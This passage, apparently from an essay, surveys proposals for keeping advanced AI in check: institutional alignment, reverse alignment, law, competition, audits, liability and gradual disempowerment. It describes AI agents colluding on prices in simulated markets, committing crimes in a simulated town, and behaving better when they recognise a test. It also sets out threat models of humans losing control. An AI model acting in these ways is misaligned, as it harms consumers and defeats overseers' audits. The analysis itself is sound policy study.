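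Weyl's own proposals are mostly about helping people act together. He thinks groups depend on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child's laughter shows them that the others see it too. The Columbia Data Science Institute reports that Weyl wants social media to label posts with the communities that endorse or reject them. He points to tools from Taiwan that sort users by viewpoint and highlight statements that opposing groups support.

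Such tools could help people notice that an AI system was harming them and agree on what to do, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the system.

### A conversation inside the machine

The sociologist James Evans and two colleagues at Google develop the same idea in more detail in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an article in Science (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, not from better individual minds. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, and Evans and his colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than he was.

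They expect the next jump to be social too, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents. They also claim that a single AI system is already a kind of society. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, supposedly do better than ordinary models because they debate themselves.

The evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and compared each with an ordinary model that its developer had built from the same starting point. They then used another AI system to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the chains of thought: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, disagreeing,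 and reconciling opposing views.

Reasoning models did these things much more often, even after the researchers allowed for their longer answers. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of its ordinary counterpart, and QwQ-32B's were 45.9 points more likely than its counterpart's. The judge also tried to identify separate voices. It found seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that suggested new phrases and another that objected to adding ideas the original lacked. It found only one in the ordinary model's attempt.

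An AI judge told to look for voices in a chain of thought may find them where there are none, so the researchers tested it on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well, and with two speakers it assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person. This shows that the judge can tell real people apart, but not that the voices in a chain of thought are anything like people, since one person doing a sum may also mutter "wait, that's wrong".

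Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style improves the answers. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Across 1,024 puzzles, its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Pushing the pattern the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent. The stronger pattern also made the model check its work more often, but the researchers estimated that checking and similar habits explained only about a fifth of the improvement.

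The researchers also trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, but not for conversation. It started to question and contradict itself anyway. Models that were first taught to imitate dialogues improved faster than those first taught to imitate monologues. One reached 38 per cent accuracy after 40 rounds of training, compared with 28 per cent for the matching model taught on monologues.

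Experiments make it likely that arguing with itself helps a model to reason, but Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. The experiment on surprise used one small model and one arithmetic game, and the evidence for large models is a correlation.

An AI system that reasons in several voices doesn't necessarily contain its own checks and balances. Members of a human committee have separate careers, consciences and friends, and any of them can resign or talk to a journalist. The voices in a chain of thought all come from one network, trained on one set of rewards. A sceptical voice may catch a mistake in a plan to defraud someone and so make the fraud more likely to succeed.

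### From training models to designing institutions

Evans and two colleagues would place most of the checks on AI outside the model. Developers now align AI systems largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which would give AI agents defined roles inside digital equivalents of courts, markets and bureaucracies. They argue that a courtroom works regardless of who the judge is because everyone knows what a judge is supposed to do.

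They also want AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts might test whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will send business school graduates with spreadsheets to investigate AI trading systems. They borrow the principle from the founders of the United States, who divided power so that no part of the government could regulate itself.

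The courtroom comparison leaves out the incentives that keep a judge within the role. A judge follows the rules partly because of training and conscience, but also because appeal courts can overturn bad rulings and a corrupt judge may go to prison. Besides defining the role, someone has to do the harder job of giving whoever fills it a reason to stay within it.

### Reverse alignment

In 2026 Weyl, Evans and Chris White, another Microsoft researcher, proposed a programme for preparing society that they call "reverse alignment". A coalition of 23 people supported their article in Noema magazine, *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Ordinary alignment changes AI systems to suit people, while reverse alignment would change laws, skills, norms and organisations so that people could use AI safely and share its benefits.

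They expect three problems if nobody does this. Companies may reorganise work faster than people can retrain, so that output grows but most people don't benefit. AI may produce text, images and code faster than anyone can check them. And governments may become far better at watching and controlling people, while people's ability to object doesn't keep up.

The last problem is that AI could remove a practical limit on how many critics a government can harass. The government has to pay investigators and lawyers to build each case, so it can pursue only so many at once. Nobody designed this expense to protect civil liberties, but it does. If AI makes investigations almost free, that protection disappears without any change in the law. Weyl and colleagues propose permanent records of every government decision that AI assists, legal AI that citizens can use to contest decisions, and more technical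 expertise for legislatures. The US Congress closed its own office for assessing technology in 1995.

They support the programme with historical examples. Industrialisation created monopolies that the American government couldn't control, and reformers responded with competition law, independent regulators and a professional civil service. India's digital identity system gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but some of the poorest people lost their food rations when identity checks failed. At a discussion described in RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, one of the article's co-authors, Galen Hines-Pierce, argued that institutions take the shape of their era's main information technology. Some participants didn't want AI to shape institutions at all, and preferred local political organising that needs no advanced computing.

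The historical examples show that societies can adapt, but slowly. Weyl and colleagues say that earlier transformations required decades of deliberate investment, whereas AI systems now change substantially within months. They also chose mostly successful examples, though they admit that a similar coalition for "smart cities" achieved little. And reverse alignment complements ordinary alignment rather than replacing it, because even a legislature with excellent technical advisers would still need a way to make a powerful AI system obey.

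### Law needs someone to punish

Law works on people partly because they fear punishment. Suppose an agent values everything it could still achieve at V, and a crime would bring it a gain of g. If the chance of punishment is p and the punishment would destroy a share s of what the agent could achieve, the threat should deter it when

p × s × V > g

Prison takes away much of a person's capacity to pursue their goals, because a person has one body and a limited number of years. But suppose a thousand copies of an AI system are working towards the same goal, and a court shuts down the copy that broke the law. The copies together lose only about a thousandth of their capacity to pursue the goal. Even if the court catches every offender, a crime is worth committing if it advances the goal by more than 0.1 per cent.

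Arbel and colleagues think law can still influence AI, because a capable agent will avoid harmful behaviour if the penalty sets its goal back by more than the behaviour advances it. The penalty must therefore fall on everything that shares the goal, so courts must know which copies of the agent share it. No country's legal system can do this quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that nobody has yet built the technical means to assign and enforce liability for AI agents across organisations as fast as the agents act.

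Deterrence also works only on offenders who respond to threats. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town of AI agents that could steal from, attack and report one another. Punished agents carried on as before, but software that blocked forbidden actions before they took effect worked every time. The study is weak evidence about AI in general, because all the agents used one developer's models, a single agent committed most of the crimes, and the researchers had helped design the system that performed best. Still, today's agents may well be hard to deter, since many have no interests beyond their current task.

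Prevention is the more promising of the two, and it is easier with computers than with people. A bank can deny an AI agent access to customers' accounts, whereas it can't make its staff physically unable to steal. Prevention works only for actions that can be identified by a fixed rule. Software can block a transfer of more than $10,000, but it can't reliably detect whether a message is misleading.

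AI may also help write the rules. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to law, to use it through contracts and lawsuits, and to help draft, interpret and enforce it. Companies already lobby for laws that suit them, but human legislators and judges can turn them down. That check weakens if the legislators rely on AI to explain what a law would do.

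### Competition needs real rivals

Competition protects people only while rival firms have to win customers from one another. Suppose two firms both sell the same two products, each of which costs $10 a unit to make. For each product, the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units the firms sell between them. If each firm chooses its output independently, each will sell 30 units of each product at $40 and make a total profit of $1,800. If each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival, each will sell 45 units at $55 and make $2,025. Customers then pay 37.5 per cent more per unit.

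AI agents can fall into this arrangement without anyone telling them to. *Institutional AI* (2026) put language models in charge of firms in simulated markets of this kind. Some markets had no rules, in some the agents had a written instruction not to collude, and in some software enforced the rules while the market was running. Enforcing the rules reduced collusion compared with both other conditions.

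This supports Evans and colleagues, because changing the surrounding institution achieved more than instructing the model. But the institution was software that its designers controlled completely, and the agents could not lobby it, bribe it or move to another country.

Competition among AI developers has another weakness. If ten competing firms run their business on the same company's model, their decisions may be much more alike than those of ten human managers. They might raise prices together without communicating, which would be very hard to prosecute because competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement.

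### Audits need people who can keep up and people who talk

An auditor has to understand what an organisation is doing before the damage is done. Human auditors manage this because they think about as fast as the people they investigate. They also get help from insiders. Merrell Williams, a paralegal working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's lawyers, secretly copied internal company documents, which newspapers published in 1994. An AI system doing Williams's job would probably have kept the documents confidential, because its developer and its user would both normally want that.

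In other respects AI is easier to audit than people. An AI system's owner can record everything it does. An auditor can put a copy in the same situation a thousand times and see how often it misbehaves, which nobody can do with a human employee. The test could still mislead if the system recognised it as a test and behaved better than usual.

AI auditors would solve the problem of speed, but it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Two auditors that each miss 10 per cent of frauds will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes. Giving government AI systems different values from commercial ones, as has been proposed, would help a little, but systems with different instructions may still share an underlying model and its blind spots.

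It also matters who keeps the records. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a version of their simulated town in which agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation was honest, central enforcement prevented crime. When it cheated, it let its own agents' crimes through and had innocent agents convicted. A record that every organisation could check prevented both. People learned the same lesson long ago from companies that chose their own auditors, so the principle transfers well to AI.

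### Liability needs an owner who can pay

Governments could also hold an AI's owner responsible rather than the AI itself, as they do with dogs and cars. In 2026 this is the most practical of the four methods, because every important AI system belongs to a company that has money and whose managers don't want to lose it.

Liability works partly by making people check what they may have to answer for. Kolt gives the example of an entrepreneur who asks AI agents to research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The agents may breach a website's terms, copy a patented design and exaggerate the sales forecast before the entrepreneur has read any of their work. Arbel and colleagues argue that the point of delegating to an agent is to avoid reviewing each decision, so owners will often fail to prevent harm even when they are liable for it.

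Liability is also least effective at preventing the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. Spending $50 million to remove the risk would greatly benefit society but lose the company money. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer or leave nobody able to sue.

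All four methods work reasonably well for AI systems that are about as capable as people and belong to someone a court can reach. They also depend on institutions that serve the public, and *Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions would continue to.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Firms and states look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could end that need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would also weaken the control people exercise deliberately over the economy, the state and culture, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Without jobs, people would have less money to spend and less bargaining power, because they couldn't strike.

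People normally use one system to correct another, as when voters get a government to regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken all these systems at once. Companies that run on AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture. If AI produced most of the culture, people could come to see keeping humans in charge as old-fashioned, and governments would then remove the rules that slowed the companies down. No AI has to plan any of this or want power for it to happen, and the result could be permanent.

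In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would shrink or lose out to its neighbours. This kept most cultures compatible with human survival. If machines do all the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are ruinous for people and still become richer and stronger.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states with educated and free citizens could outcompete others. On this view, even an AI assistant perfectly loyal to you would not protect you, because it could explain that your government no longer needed you but couldn't change that.

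Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a well-established democracy when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a government gains a huge income that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, run its oil platforms and defend its borders. No country has yet been able to do without its population entirely, so the claim has never really been tested.

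### An economy with nobody in it

Scott Alexander had imagined the extreme case years earlier in the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, which begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent buys the car to take a child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business algorithm. Each decision raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, which now sells batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and the economy grows rapidly without benefiting anyone.

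In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever and cover the universe in steel and robots. Something slightly similar has already happened on a small scale, when two pricing algorithms reacting to each other raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million.

Alexander raised an objection to his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares, so every chain of trade should lead back to a person who wants something. A closed loop of companies could form only by accident, since no customer would pay for one.

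He thought the chain might still go wrong if it were long enough. If each company makes small errors in serving the purposes of the one before it, the errors build up. If there are a hundred companies between a mine and its final customers, and each preserves 99 per cent of the purpose that reaches it, only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original purpose survives. Human owners could correct some of this drift, but only if they understood what their companies were doing.

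Alexander also explains why such companies would be hard to regulate. If a government banned Uber, someone could release a program that matched drivers with passengers, took payment in a digital currency and used part of the income to rent computers. The police could arrest the programmer, but the service would carry on. Alexander argues that because such a company has no offices or staff to put pressure on, the political problem of regulating companies becomes the technical problem of giving AI the right goals. But he didn't expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before an automated economy developed.

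### Did people ever have control?

The economist Tyler Cowen found the argument for gradual disempowerment clever but unconvincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. Any one person would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but it is almost always too divided to do so. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to unite against humanity either. Good models are cheap to copy, so he expects many owners, many rivals and "checks and balances forever".

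Cowen is right that the paper doesn't show that AI systems would collude, but its argument doesn't require collusion. The number of working horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 without any conspiracy, because farmers and hauliers each bought a tractor or a lorry that did the work more cheaply. Rivalry between the owners didn't protect the animals, because none of the owners needed them any more.

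Unlike horses, people own things, as Tom Davidson points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappear, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn for themselves.

Human ownership of wealth is a good defence as long as the AI systems that manage it are faithful, so a great deal still depends on alignment. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while people earn the same return but spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year. AI systems would need about 150 years to own half. If the AI systems that manage people's money did it so badly or dishonestly that people's return was 10 percentage points lower, AI systems would own half in less than 40 years.

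Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment is mostly a new way of looking at two familiar dangers: people may lose control to misaligned AI, or the few people who own aligned AI may gain control over everyone else. He thinks a third outcome, in which everybody loses power even though AI is aligned, is about ten times less likely, because a few dozen leaders of governments and companies could see it coming and agree to stop it. He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a faithful AI might give them more of what they want.

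One weakness in this reply is that people can keep formal power without having real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. Owners who understood nothing about their companies might end up in the same position. However, the comparison also supports the reply, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and drove out another.

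Property also depends on a state that protects it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares or government payments has no other income if the state stops enforcing their claim. Even if Davidson is right that a small elite would remain in control, that would be little comfort to everyone else.

His most practical argument is that people can wait. A sudden takeover by AI might leave no time to react, but people would see a gradual loss of influence as it happened and could use better AI to work out what to do. This is plausible for the early stages. But people would have to respond using the same powers they were losing, such as the ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track how much influence AI has, keep humans in charge of critical decisions, and tax AI's revenues to support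 people. These measures would be much easier to pass while governments still need the people asking for them.
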